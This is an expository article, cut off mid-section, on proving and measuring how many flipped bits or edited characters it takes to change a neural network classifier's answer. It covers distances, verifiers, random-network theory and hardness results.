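# Worst-case robustness of neural networks to flipped bits and altered characters in strings

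## Strings, distances and worst-case guarantees

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the topic of a news story or the digit in a small picture. Training on examples sets the numbers inside the function, called weights. A classifier that does very well on ordinary inputs can still switch to a wrong label after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input. Worst-case robustness concerns the most damaging change that a given set of rules allows, however unlikely that change is in everyday use.

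Strings suit this study because changes to them can be counted, as flipped bits or as added or missing characters. A statement such as "no two flips can change this answer" is therefore either true or false, and a computer can sometimes prove it.

### Three kinds of reader

The simplest network that reads strings takes n bits and returns a label. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) studied networks of this type in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. They converted 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits to black and white, so that each image was a string of 256 bits, and trained each network to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 2. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The whole network is therefore a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^256 possible strings.

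A text classifier may take characters instead. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) analyses networks that take each character as a vector with one entry per symbol of the alphabet. The entry for that character is 1 and the rest are 0. With the alphabet a, b, c, the word "cab" becomes (0,0,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0). An adversary cannot flip these bits one by one, because a vector such as (1,0,1) stands for no character. Replacing c with a changes two entries at once. The number of vectors varies with the length of the sentence, so the adversary can insert and delete characters as well as replace them.

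The third network is a digit classifier that labels a row of pictures one at a time, so it never processes the string as a whole. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) consider rows of pictures of 0s and 1s, where four pictures might produce the string "0110". Misclassifying one picture changes only that character.

Attackers can also flip bits in the memory that holds a network's weights, as *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes, but that is a different problem because it changes the network rather than the input string.

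### Margins and allowed changes

A classifier arrives at its label by way of scores. The network computes one number per class, and the label is the class with the highest number. The margin on an input x whose right class is y is

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x),

where f_j(x) is the score of class j. Suppose that a story about sport scores 4.1 for sport, 3.6 for business and 0.2 for science. The margin is 0.5 and the answer is right. An edit that takes 0.3 from sport and adds 0.3 to business brings the margin to −0.1, and now the answer is wrong. In a bit reader with a single output neuron, the weighted sum and its threshold play the part of the two scores.

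The perturbation set of an input contains every altered input the adversary may choose. A network is robust on that input if the margin is positive on every member of the set. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, require a positive margin on every string within k character edits of the original sentence, so their guarantee does not cover a string k + 1 edits away.

Deciding which strings belong in the perturbation set takes judgement. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on networks that match text with images, notes that some researchers let the adversary replace a character only with one of its neighbours on an English keyboard, so that the result looks like a typo. It also cites a finding that changing one character can turn a word into another word and make a text-to-image model generate a different object. The model has arguably made no mistake, since it drew what the new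 string describes. Including such strings in the perturbation set means counting correct behaviour as failure.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most perturbation sets contain everything within some distance of the original. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, which for bits is the number of flips. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ at the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2.

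The Levenshtein distance is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, and the strings may have different lengths. "Price" becomes "prince" with one insertion, so the distance is 1. One can compute it from the left:

- If the first characters agree, drop both and carry on.
- If they differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of three distances: after dropping the first character of both strings (a substitution), of the original only (a deletion), or of the target only (an insertion).
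- If one string runs out, the distance is the length of what remains of the other.

In the example, removing the matching letters p, r and i leaves "ce" and "nce". Deleting the n makes the two strings equal, so the total is 1.

Hamming and Levenshtein distances can differ greatly. The strings 01010101 and 10101010 differ at all eight positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the leading 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first into the second. For strings of equal length, the Levenshtein distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, because substituting at each differing position turns one string into the other. A guarantee against any two edits therefore covers any two substitutions, but a guarantee against two substitutions does not cover a deletion and an insertion that shift the whole string by one place.

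Pictures in shades of grey need another measure, since a distortion there usually moves every pixel a little. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, and the usual rule caps it at a number ε (epsilon):

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

An ℓ∞ rule with ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at once, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.42 may end up anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. A Hamming rule lets only a few pixels change, but each of those may take any value. Neither rule can replace the other. For example, if pixels can only be black or white, an ℓ∞ rule with ε below 1 allows no change, and one with ε = 1 allows every possible picture.

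### Worst case and average case

A toy classifier reads eight bits and chooses the higher-scoring of two classes. The score of class 1 is ten times the first bit plus the sum of the other seven, and the score of class 0 is always 9. On the string 10110100, class 1 scores 13 and wins by 4. Flipping any one of the last seven bits changes that score to 12 or 14, and even setting all seven to 0 leaves it at 10, so class 1 still wins. Flipping only the first bit lowers the score to 3, and the classifier chooses class 0. A single flip chosen at random therefore leaves the answer unchanged with probability 7/8, but the classifier is not robust to the worst-case flip.

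In a longer string, a single vulnerable position is harder to find by random testing. If flipping only one of 256 positions causes a failure, a tester who tries 100 random single flips has about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

Shi and colleagues found both extremes in trained networks. In a network that told 0 from 1, many pixels along the right and bottom borders had no effect on the output, even if an adversary flipped all of them. In another network, which told 1 from 2 with 96.93% accuracy on test images, flipping one well-chosen pixel changed the label of some images. The accuracy figure does not measure this sensitivity because it was calculated on unaltered images.

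Average-case figures indicate how often a poor scan or a careless typist will cause trouble, which may be all an operator needs to know if nobody is attacking the system. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of large language models, covers six kinds of corruption, including keyboard typos and substituted characters, and also includes a deliberate attack called HotFlip. HotFlip uses the network's gradients (how strongly the output responds to each part of the input) to compute which replacement will do the most harm. The study compares HotFlip's edits with random replacements at the same positions, so any difference in their effects must come from the choice of replacement.

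### Attacks and proofs

Trying every member of a perturbation set is rarely practical. A 256-bit string has only 256 possible single-bit flips, but about 175 million ways to flip exactly four bits. Researchers therefore bound the true worst-case figure from above and below.

An attack searches the set for a string that changes the network's answer. If it finds one, anyone can check the result by running the network on that string. If an attack succeeds with five flips and a proof rules out every change of up to two flips, the robustness radius, which is the smallest number of changes that alters the answer, is 3, 4 or 5. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better proof can raise the lower one, but the radius is known exactly only when the two bounds are equal.

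A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let it answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true". It is complete if, given enough time, it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that runs an attack and answers "true" whenever the attack fails provides no guarantee, but it is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because an attack cannot find a damaging input when none exists.

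Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain every score the network can reach on the perturbation set, but these bounds are wider than the true range. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes the outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. For example, suppose two neurons both output the same number x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first output minus the second. The margin is always 0.5, but a method that keeps only the range of each neuron has to allow for a first output of 0 and a second of 1. Its lower bound is therefore −0.5, so it cannot rule out an error.

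The annual competition for verifiers penalises wrong answers but not failures to answer. Under the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guessed "proved" whenever it was stuck would gain only if fewer than one in sixteen of its guesses were wrong. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that claims a counterexample, and the organisers check the counterexample by running the network on it.

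That procedure doesn't catch a false proof if every tool misses the counterexample. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), addresses this gap by including only problems that have counterexamples. The designers made some of these counterexamples hard for standard attacks to find. A tool that reports a proof on one of these problems probably has a bug, and a person who took a failed attack for a proof would make the same error.

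Proofs that a verifier is sound usually assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. In double precision, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences in order and precision, and the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs those networks produced when actually run.

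We can't judge a classifier from its robustness on a single input, so researchers report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves safe against every allowed change. On AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reach 38.80% when the adversary may make one character edit and 13.93% for two. The other 61.20% in the one-edit case includes stories that the network mislabels without any edit and stories that an edit causes it to mislabel, but it may also include stories that withstand every edit without the method being able to prove it. Verified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change, while attacks provide an upper bound.

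### Changes in the input, errors in the output

Two counts come out of all this, and they are easy to confuse because the Hamming distance can appear in both.

For a network that reads bits or characters, worst-case robustness is the smallest number of bit flips or character edits an adversary needs to make it mislabel a single input. The certified radius is a number of changes up to which the label is proven to stay the same.

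For a classifier that reads a string from a row of pictures, robustness is measured by counting errors in the output. If the pictures show 0110 and the classifier returns 0011, it has misread two digits. A limit ε on changes to the pixels sets the adversary's budget. Banerjee and Singh call the largest number of characters that can be misread within that budget the worst-case Hamming distance, and a lower value is better. They also require the same distortion on every picture in the row, as a faulty input device would produce.

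An attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case number of misreadings, and a proof gives an upper limit. If one distortion makes a network misread five of twenty pictures, the worst case is at least five, and a proof might show that it is never more than nine. Banerjee and Singh compute proved upper limits of this sort. A high upper limit may mean that the network is fragile or that the proof is loose, and it is not possible to tell which from the limit alone.

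## How many input bits must flip before the answer changes

For a network that reads bits, the robustness radius of a string is the Hamming distance from it to the nearest string with a different label. Shi and colleagues write this, for a classifier f and a string x, as

r_f(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d is the Hamming distance. A radius of 5 means that some choice of five flips changes the answer and no choice of four does. If f gives every string the same label, no such x′ exists and the radius is infinite.

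Each input has its own radius, so a description of the whole network needs a summary. The mean radius is the average over all 2^n strings of n bits, with equal weight on each:

mr(f) = (1/2^n) × the sum of r_f(x) over all x.

The maximum radius is the radius of the string whose label is hardest to change. Both figures cover every possible string, including those that nobody would feed to the network. Nearly all possible black-and-white pictures are of that kind, because they look like random static rather than recognisable digits. An average over test images is therefore a separate measurement, and it can give a very different result.

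### A neuron with three inputs

Shi and colleagues use a neuron small enough to check by hand. It has three input bits, A, B and C, and outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

| A, B, C | Weighted sum | Output | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1.05 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
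| 0, 1, 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,0,0), flipping A lowers the sum from 1.15 to 0, which is below the threshold of 0.52, so the radius is 1. At (1,1,0), the three single flips give sums of 0.95, 1.15 and 1.05. All are above the threshold, so an adversary has to flip two bits, for instance A and B. The eight radii add up to 10, so their mean is 1.25, and the largest is 2.

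This neuron outputs 1 whenever at least two of the statements A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 are true. Any other weights that give the same truth table would produce the same radii.

In a single neuron, each flip moves the weighted sum by a fixed amount, whatever happens to the other bits, so one can find the radius by flipping bits from most to least damaging until the output changes. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one flip depends on the others, so this procedure may use more flips than necessary.

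### When one flip should change the answer

The parity function outputs 1 if a string contains an odd number of 1s. Any single flip changes the parity, so every string has radius 1, the lowest possible. A network that computes parity correctly must be this sensitive, because if it kept its answer after one flip, it would be wrong about one of the two strings. Parity checks rely on this sensitivity to detect a single corrupted bit. A classifier that gives every string the same label has an infinite radius but is useless.

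So a small radius is a defect only if the right answer should have stayed the same. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that researchers have used three different tests of whether an altered string x′ counts as a success for the adversary. Write h for the classifier and c for the true labels:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the answer differs from the classifier's earlier answer.
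- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the true label of the original string.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the altered string itself.

Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests, an adversary needs only one flip to defeat a network that computes parity perfectly. Under the error-region test, the adversary can never succeed, because the network makes no errors. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test for general use. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also adopts it for bit strings, partly because the true function then always has the lowest possible risk, whereas a wrong function can have lower risk than the true one under the other tests.

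The robustness radius measures how many bits must flip before the prediction changes, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. It agrees with the error-region test if the network labels the original correctly and the true label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. Small changes to pictures of digits usually meet the second condition, since a 2 with three flipped pixels still looks like a 2. A radius of 1 is therefore a weakness for digits. If every bit of a string carries meaning, a flip can change the true label, so a small radius alone doesn't show whether the network was wrong to change its prediction.

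### How large the mean radius can be

Parity has the smallest possible radius. To find the largest, we require a classifier to give each label to half of all strings, which rules out the constant function. The majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are 1, meets this requirement. Its radius on a string of n bits is roughly the gap between the number of 1s and n/2. Over all strings, the radius averages about √(n/(2π)) + 1/2, which is 6.9 for 256 bits and 11.7 for 784.

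No evenly split function does better than the majority function. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, which Diochnos and colleagues use for their own bounds. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within some distance of a centre. By the inequality, adding every string within r flips of a set produces a set at least as large as doing the same to a Hamming ball of the same starting size. The strings with few 1s form such a ball, so the majority function keeps its two labels as far apart as possible.

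Applying the inequality to the set of strings that a classifier gets wrong bounds the number of flips needed to reach an error. If a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly random n-bit strings, an adversary needs on average only about 1.17√n flips, or 33 at 784 bits. This holds for every classifier and every task, regardless of training. Quadrupling the length of the strings only doubles the number of flips, so longer strings offer less protection in proportion to their length. The bound does not transfer directly to practical data such as images or speech, which are not uniformly random strings.

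### Networks with random weights

A neural network before training has random weights, and one might expect it to compute something close to a random function. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved otherwise. They studied very wide networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive numbers alone. The sign of a single output gives the label. For any given string of n bits, with n large, the average distance to the nearest differently classified string is at least

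√(n/(2π ln n)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average runs over the random draws of the weights. For n = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 picture, this is 4.33.

When the bits of a given string are flipped in random order, without repeats, the average number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3, or roughly 260 flips out of 784. An adversary who picks the bits well needs about one-sixtieth as many.

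Random networks are far more stable than uniformly random Boolean functions, in which a coin toss decides the label of each string. In such a function, the nearest string with a different label is almost always one flip away, because the chance that all n neighbours share the original label is 1 in 2^n. Random flips change the label after two steps on average, since each step has an even chance of changing it. The mean radius of random networks is lower than that of the majority function by a factor of only about √(ln n), which is 2.6 at 784 bits.

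#### The Gaussian-process argument

In the proof, the weights are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance scaled to the width of the layer, and the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Each neuron adds up a huge number of small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its value has a normal distribution. By the same reasoning, the outputs on any collection of strings are jointly normal. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is 0, the correlations between pairs of outputs describe it completely.

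In this case the correlation between a network's outputs on two strings depends only on the fraction of bits at which the strings differ. For a ReLU network without bias terms, it is about 1 − 2h/n when a small number h of the n bits are flipped. For the networks in the experiments, which had two hidden layers, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 0.9975 after one flip in 784 bits and 0.49 when half the bits differ. Outputs on nearby strings are almost equal, so they rarely have different signs.

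The distance itself comes from weighing two exponentials against each other:

1. Measure outputs in standard deviations and suppose that the output on x is z, with z positive. After h flips, the output on the new string is normal, with a mean close to z and a standard deviation of about 2√(h/n).
2. The label changes if the output falls below 0. The probability of this for any one string is about exp(−z²n/(8h)).
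3. An adversary with h flips can choose among all the strings at distance h. When h is of the order of √n, there are about exp(½ h ln n) of them.
4. The expected number of label-changing strings is the product. It switches from almost none to enormously many where the two exponents cancel, at h = (z/2)√(n/ln n).

The average size of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Putting this in for z gives the formula in the theorem.

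The argument guarantees only that the formula is a lower bound. If the expected number of label-changing strings goes to zero, so does the probability that even one exists. An expected number that goes to infinity is weaker evidence that most networks have such strings, since a few unusual networks could account for the high average. The evidence that the formula is also a good estimate comes mainly from the experiments.

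The same picture explains why random flips have so little effect. In a 784-bit string, a typical flip moves the output up or down by about 0.07 standard deviations, and these moves mostly cancel. If they were independent, their total would reach one standard deviation after n/4 flips, or 196. The n/4 figure is a heuristic, but the average number of random flips needed to change the answer has been proven to be at least some positive constant times n. An adversary instead picks the best of the 784 possible flips each time. Each pick moves the output about 0.26 standard deviations in the same direction, so about four flips move it a whole standard deviation.

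#### How well the theory fits

De Palma and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 random networks for each string length, with layers as wide as the input. For strings of about 100 bits or more, the distances followed the predicted curve. The fitted constant was 0.405, close to the theoretical value of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

They found these distances with a greedy search, which repeatedly flips whichever bit pushes the output furthest towards zero. Since this is an attack, it can overestimate the radius but never underestimate it. As a check, they ran exhaustive searches at 50, 100 and 150 bits and got similar distributions. However, each search used its own sample of random networks, so the comparison does not show that greedy search finds the true radius of each string. At 150 bits, the two searches gave 31.6% and 29.1% for radius 1. These figures would be identical if the networks were the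 same, because greedy search always finds a single damaging flip if there is one.

The distance also varies widely around its average, because it is proportional to the size of the output and many outputs are close to zero. By the formula, about 28.5% of 150-bit strings are a single flip from the boundary, very near the 29.1% found by the exhaustive search. For 784-bit strings the formula gives about 15%, even though the average distance is above 4.

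With tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the distance still grows like √(n/ln n), but the factor in front can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network of ordinary size could have a much smaller radius than 4.33.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extends the result to real-valued inputs and to almost any architecture, including convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. It measures distance by adding up the sizes of all changes to the input, and proves that the distance needed to alter the label again grows at least like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound has explicit constants, but they are too weak to use on a particular network. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs of size 1, it guarantees with probability one half that no total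 change below 0.14 alters the label, but flipping a single bit from −1 to 1 is already a change of 2.

### Trained networks and handwritten digits

Whether a trained network keeps a large radius depends on the task. For example, as De Palma and colleagues point out, a network that learns to output the last bit of its input has radius 1 on every string.

The experiments on trained networks used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each image was turned into 784 bits by comparing every pixel with a threshold. 400 networks with two hidden layers were trained to tell odd digits from even ones, and their average test accuracy was 98.8%. On random strings, the greedy search gave an average distance very close to 4.33, about the same as without training. On real digits, the average distance was much larger. In a set of 20 networks, the search needed an average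 of 10.47 flips to change the answer for correctly classified test images and 2.30 for misclassified ones. For training images, the averages were 10.61 and 1.42.

The network is more likely to be wrong about an image if a few flips can change its answer, so an operator could send such images to a person. As in random networks, the size of the output predicts how many flips are needed, and reading it takes much less computation than finding that number directly.

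Shi and colleagues measured radii exactly by converting each network into a logical circuit. Two of their small convolutional networks distinguished 1s from 2s in the 256-bit pictures from the USPS digit collection. The networks differed only in the random starting point of training. Their accuracies were similar, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but the first had a mean radius of 11.77 and a maximum of 27, while the second had a mean of 3.62 and a maximum of 13.

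The gap is narrower over the test images alone. The average radius was 4.47 for the network with 98.18% accuracy and 2.61 for the network with 96.93% accuracy. Only the less accurate network has images whose label can change when a single pixel is flipped. The paper suggests checking such images for anomalies in the data or weaknesses in the classifier, and favoring the network with the larger radius when accuracies are similar. That preference is sensible for digits, but it assumes that a few flipped pixels never turn a 1 into a 2.

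### Are real images farther from the boundary than noise?

The results of the two studies on digit images seem to conflict. Real images are more than twice as far from the boundary as random strings in the MNIST experiments, but closer to it than the average string in the USPS networks.

| Networks | Input bits | How the distance was found | Mean over random or all strings | Mean over test images |
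|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues, odd or even | 784 | Greedy search | About 4.33 | 10.47 (correctly classified) |
| Shi and colleagues, 98.18% accuracy | 256 | Exact | 11.77 | 4.47 |
| Shi and colleagues, 96.93% accuracy | 256 | Exact | 3.62 | 2.61 |

There is no contradiction in the mathematics, because the theorem covers only untrained networks. But the ordering is reversed, and that needs an explanation.

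Some differences in method can explain only a little of the gap between real images and noise. The MNIST average of 10.47 leaves out misclassified images, but at 98.8% accuracy, including them would lower it by only about 0.1. Greedy search can overestimate distances, and nobody has checked it against exhaustive search on trained networks. But to reverse the ordering, greedy search would have to overstate the distances of real images by a factor of more than two while staying accurate on noise, which is possible but would be surprising.

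String length matters more. Radii tend to grow with √n, so it helps to divide them by √n. For test images, the scaled radii are 0.37 for the MNIST networks and 0.28 and 0.16 for the USPS ones, a moderate difference. For random strings, they are 0.15 for the MNIST networks, 0.23 for the 96.93% network and 0.74 for the 98.18% network, which is by far the largest discrepancy.

The isoperimetric inequality limits the mean radius of a 256-bit classifier that splits all strings evenly to about 6.9. This network has a mean radius of 11.77, so it must give the same label to at least nine in ten of all possible strings. The true share is probably higher, because with the filter sizes and steps given in the paper, the filters never reach the last three rows and columns of the picture, and only 169 pixels can affect the answer. For 169 bits, the limit on an evenly split function is about 5.7, and a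 mean of 11.77 requires at least 95% of strings to share a label.

Most of the 11.77 therefore comes from static that the network assigns to one digit by a wide margin. The reason is conjecture, but training has to place the boundary somewhere between real 1s and real 2s, so both kinds of image may lie fairly near it while static lies far to one side. Counting how many strings get each label could test this, and the circuits that Shi and colleagues build make that count easy.

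That conjecture does not fully explain the result for the 96.93% network, because its mean of 3.62 is within the limit for an even split, yet its test images are still closer to the boundary than the average string. Architecture is another possible explanation. The MNIST networks were fully connected, with 784 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, whereas the USPS networks passed nine positions of a small grid to one output neuron. Shi and colleagues also trained with smooth activations and replaced them with hard steps afterwards, which could have moved the boundary towards the images. No experiment separates these possibilities, and two USPS networks are a small sample compared with 400.

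The follow-up by De Palma and colleagues gives further evidence that neither ordering always holds. On greyscale MNIST images, training brought random images closer to the boundary but left real ones at about the same distance as in random networks. On CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs, training reduced both distances by roughly half an order of magnitude. Their explanation, also a conjecture, is that MNIST is easier because its digits share a uniform black background and fill most of the image. The average distance over realistic images is more relevant to a digit reader's safety than the average over all strings.

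### Counts for individual images

*BDD4BNN* (2021), which introduces a tool of the same name, reports exact results for individual MNIST images. The networks classify all ten digits and are binarized, meaning their weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The tool searches for the largest number of flips that can never change the answer, which is one less than the radius.

Three of the networks took images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels and had accuracies between 71% and 77%. The test used one image of each digit. In the 17 correctly classified cases, the radius ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged about 2.4, and a single flip changed the answer in six of them. A larger network, with 784 inputs and 88.23% accuracy, was more robust. No set of up to six flips changed its answer on eight of the ten images, but a single flip changed its answer on the 1, and it misclassified the 5 before any bits were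 flipped. The reported value is 6 for all eight robust images, possibly because the search stopped there. If so, their radii could be well above 7.

The same experiments show that damaging combinations of flips can be rare. In one of the 10-by-10 networks, two flips were enough to change the label of the 2. When the tool allowed up to 3% of the strings in the neighbourhood to be misclassified, the safe distance for that image rose from 1 to 4, so a string picked at random within four flips would be classified correctly at least 97% of the time.

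Counts of changed pixels in grey images measure something different from counts of flipped bits. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an algorithm that found 11 of 784 MNIST pixels whose manipulation could turn one digit into any of the other nine, but found no such set of 10. This is consistent with the paper's theory, which predicts that about m + 1 pixels should be enough for m classes, whatever the image size, because the adversary can change each chosen pixel by as much as necessary. A bit has only one other value, so the number of flips needed can grow with the number of input bits.

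### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on methods for checking networks and has added little to the averages above. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) study networks built from logic gates instead of multiplications. They translate questions about global robustness (robustness on all inputs, not just a chosen few) into logical formulas for an automatic solver, and test the method on five datasets.

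Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, search for the smallest set of pixel flips that changes an image's label. They express the network, the limit on flips and the requirement of a new label as one minimisation problem over bits, which they give to general-purpose solvers. On binarized MNIST images of four sizes, one solver found a set of flips that met every condition each time, and they confirmed the changed label by running the original network. In the full-size example, a small number of flips changed the label from 2 to 6.

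These results are weak evidence of how robust a good classifier would be. The ten-class networks had test accuracies of only 41% to 66%, and the solver was allowed many flips, up to 128 of a chosen 256 pixels in full-size pictures. Singh and colleagues kept the networks small so that the solvers could handle them, and they describe the networks as test cases for the method. They do not report a mean radius. Their successful solver is a heuristic that does not prove its answer is minimal, so each set of flips it finds gives only an upper bound on the radius.

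## Why the exact number of flips is hard to compute

The most direct way to find a robustness radius is to try each flip alone, then every pair, then every triple, and stop at the first string that gets a different label. This always gives the exact answer, but it soon takes too long. A 256-bit image has 8,809,549,056 variants at exactly five flips, and a computer that runs the network a million times a second needs about two and a half hours to try them all. At exactly ten flips there are about 2.8 × 10^17 variants, which would take the same computer about 8,800 years.

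Cleverer methods avoid most of this work on some networks, but none is fast on every network, and there is strong evidence that no method ever will be.

### A single neuron is easy

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for one neuron, a simple procedure finds the radius without any search. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 on a string. The importance of a bit is the amount by which the weighted sum falls when that bit flips. A bit with weight w has importance w if it is 1 and −w if it is 0. Flipping a bit of negative importance raises the sum, so an adversary does not flip it. The adversary flips the others from most to least important and stops when the sum drops below the threshold.

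Take the weights 3, −5 and −2, the string 101 and a threshold of −5. The sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and the importances are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping the second bit lowers the sum to −4, which is still above the threshold. Flipping the first bit as well lowers it to −7, which is below the threshold, so the radius is 2.

The procedure is exact because flipping bits lowers the sum by precisely their total importance. No set of k bits has a larger total than the k most important ones, so if flipping those doesn't change the output, flipping any other k bits won't either. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the neuron's description.

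Hidden layers break this argument, because the flips no longer act independently.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the running time grows with input length. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time stays below some fixed power of that length, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that fast algorithms can answer.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can at most k flips change this label?" is in NP because the altered string is such a proof, and a computer can check it by counting the flipped bits and running the network once. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Does the radius exceed k?" is in coNP because a single string within k flips that changes the label proves the answer is "no", while a "yes" is a claim about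 every string within k flips.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that none exists, or equivalently, that P and NP are different.

Shi and colleagues prove that the radius question is coNP-complete for Boolean functions. They start from a problem already known to be coNP-complete: whether a formula made of AND-terms joined by ORs is true whatever values its variables take. A short construction turns this into a question about a radius:

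1. Take such a formula f with n variables, add a new variable L, and let g be "f or L".
2. Start from the string of all 1s. Since L is 1, g is true there.
3. If f is always true, so is g. No flips can change its value, and the radius is infinite.
4. If some assignment makes f false, the same assignment with L = 0 makes g false. It differs from the starting string in at most n + 1 places, so the radius is at most n + 1.

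The radius therefore exceeds n + 1 exactly when f is always true, so a fast way to compute radii would also be a fast way to check whether any formula is always true. The extra variable is needed because formulas that are always false also have an infinite radius. With it, g cannot be always false, because L can make it true.

For example, let f be "(A and B) or (not A)". It is false only when A = 1 and B = 0. Starting from A = B = L = 1, an adversary has to flip both B and L to make g false, so the radius is 2. Adding the term "or (A and not B)" to f makes f always true, so the radius becomes infinite.

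This proof is about logical formulas, but networks can imitate them. Barceló and colleagues build each logic gate from ReLU neurons:

- "Not x" is max(0, 1 − x).
- The AND of m inputs is max(0, sum of the inputs − (m − 1)).
- An OR is a combination of these two, because "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)".

Any logical circuit can be converted into a ReLU network of moderate size, so questions that are hard to answer about circuits are also hard to answer about ReLU networks. Barceló and colleagues conclude that deciding whether k flips can change a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, even if the network has only a few layers.

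Brute force takes roughly n^k runs of the network, which can be too many even when k is small. Some NP-complete problems have algorithms whose running time is exponential in k alone, such as 2^k times the length of the input, but the flip problem probably does not. The same paper shows that for ReLU networks with weights of limited precision, the flip problem is at least as hard as problems for which researchers believe no such algorithm exists. Under a related assumption, it is also strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

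### The average is harder still

Computing a mean radius requires knowing how many strings have each radius. Questions about counts involve the complexity class PP, whose typical problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true, rather than whether at least one does, as in NP. A fast algorithm for a PP-complete problem would make every problem in NP fast to solve, but researchers do not expect the converse to hold.

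Shi and colleagues show that the part of the mean radius that comes from strings with label 1 is PP-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PP. They take a formula f and form "f and L", where L is a new variable. Every string with label 1 has L = 1, and flipping L alone changes the label, so all these strings have radius 1. The sum of their radii is therefore the number of assignments that make f true, and counting those is a standard hard problem. The proof leaves out strings with label 0, so it does not settle how hard the full average is to compute.

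Counting is hard even for one neuron. Barceló and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem of counting how many selections from a list of items stay within a weight limit, with the items' weights as the neuron's weights. This result can be combined with the construction of Shi and colleagues because, if f is a single neuron, "f and L" can also be written as one by giving L a very large weight and raising the threshold by the same amount. So for a single neuron, the radius of any given string takes linear time to find, but the average radius over all strings with label 1 is hard to compute.

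Counting for one neuron is fast, however, if the weights are small whole numbers. Such weights also make some of the exact methods below practical.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

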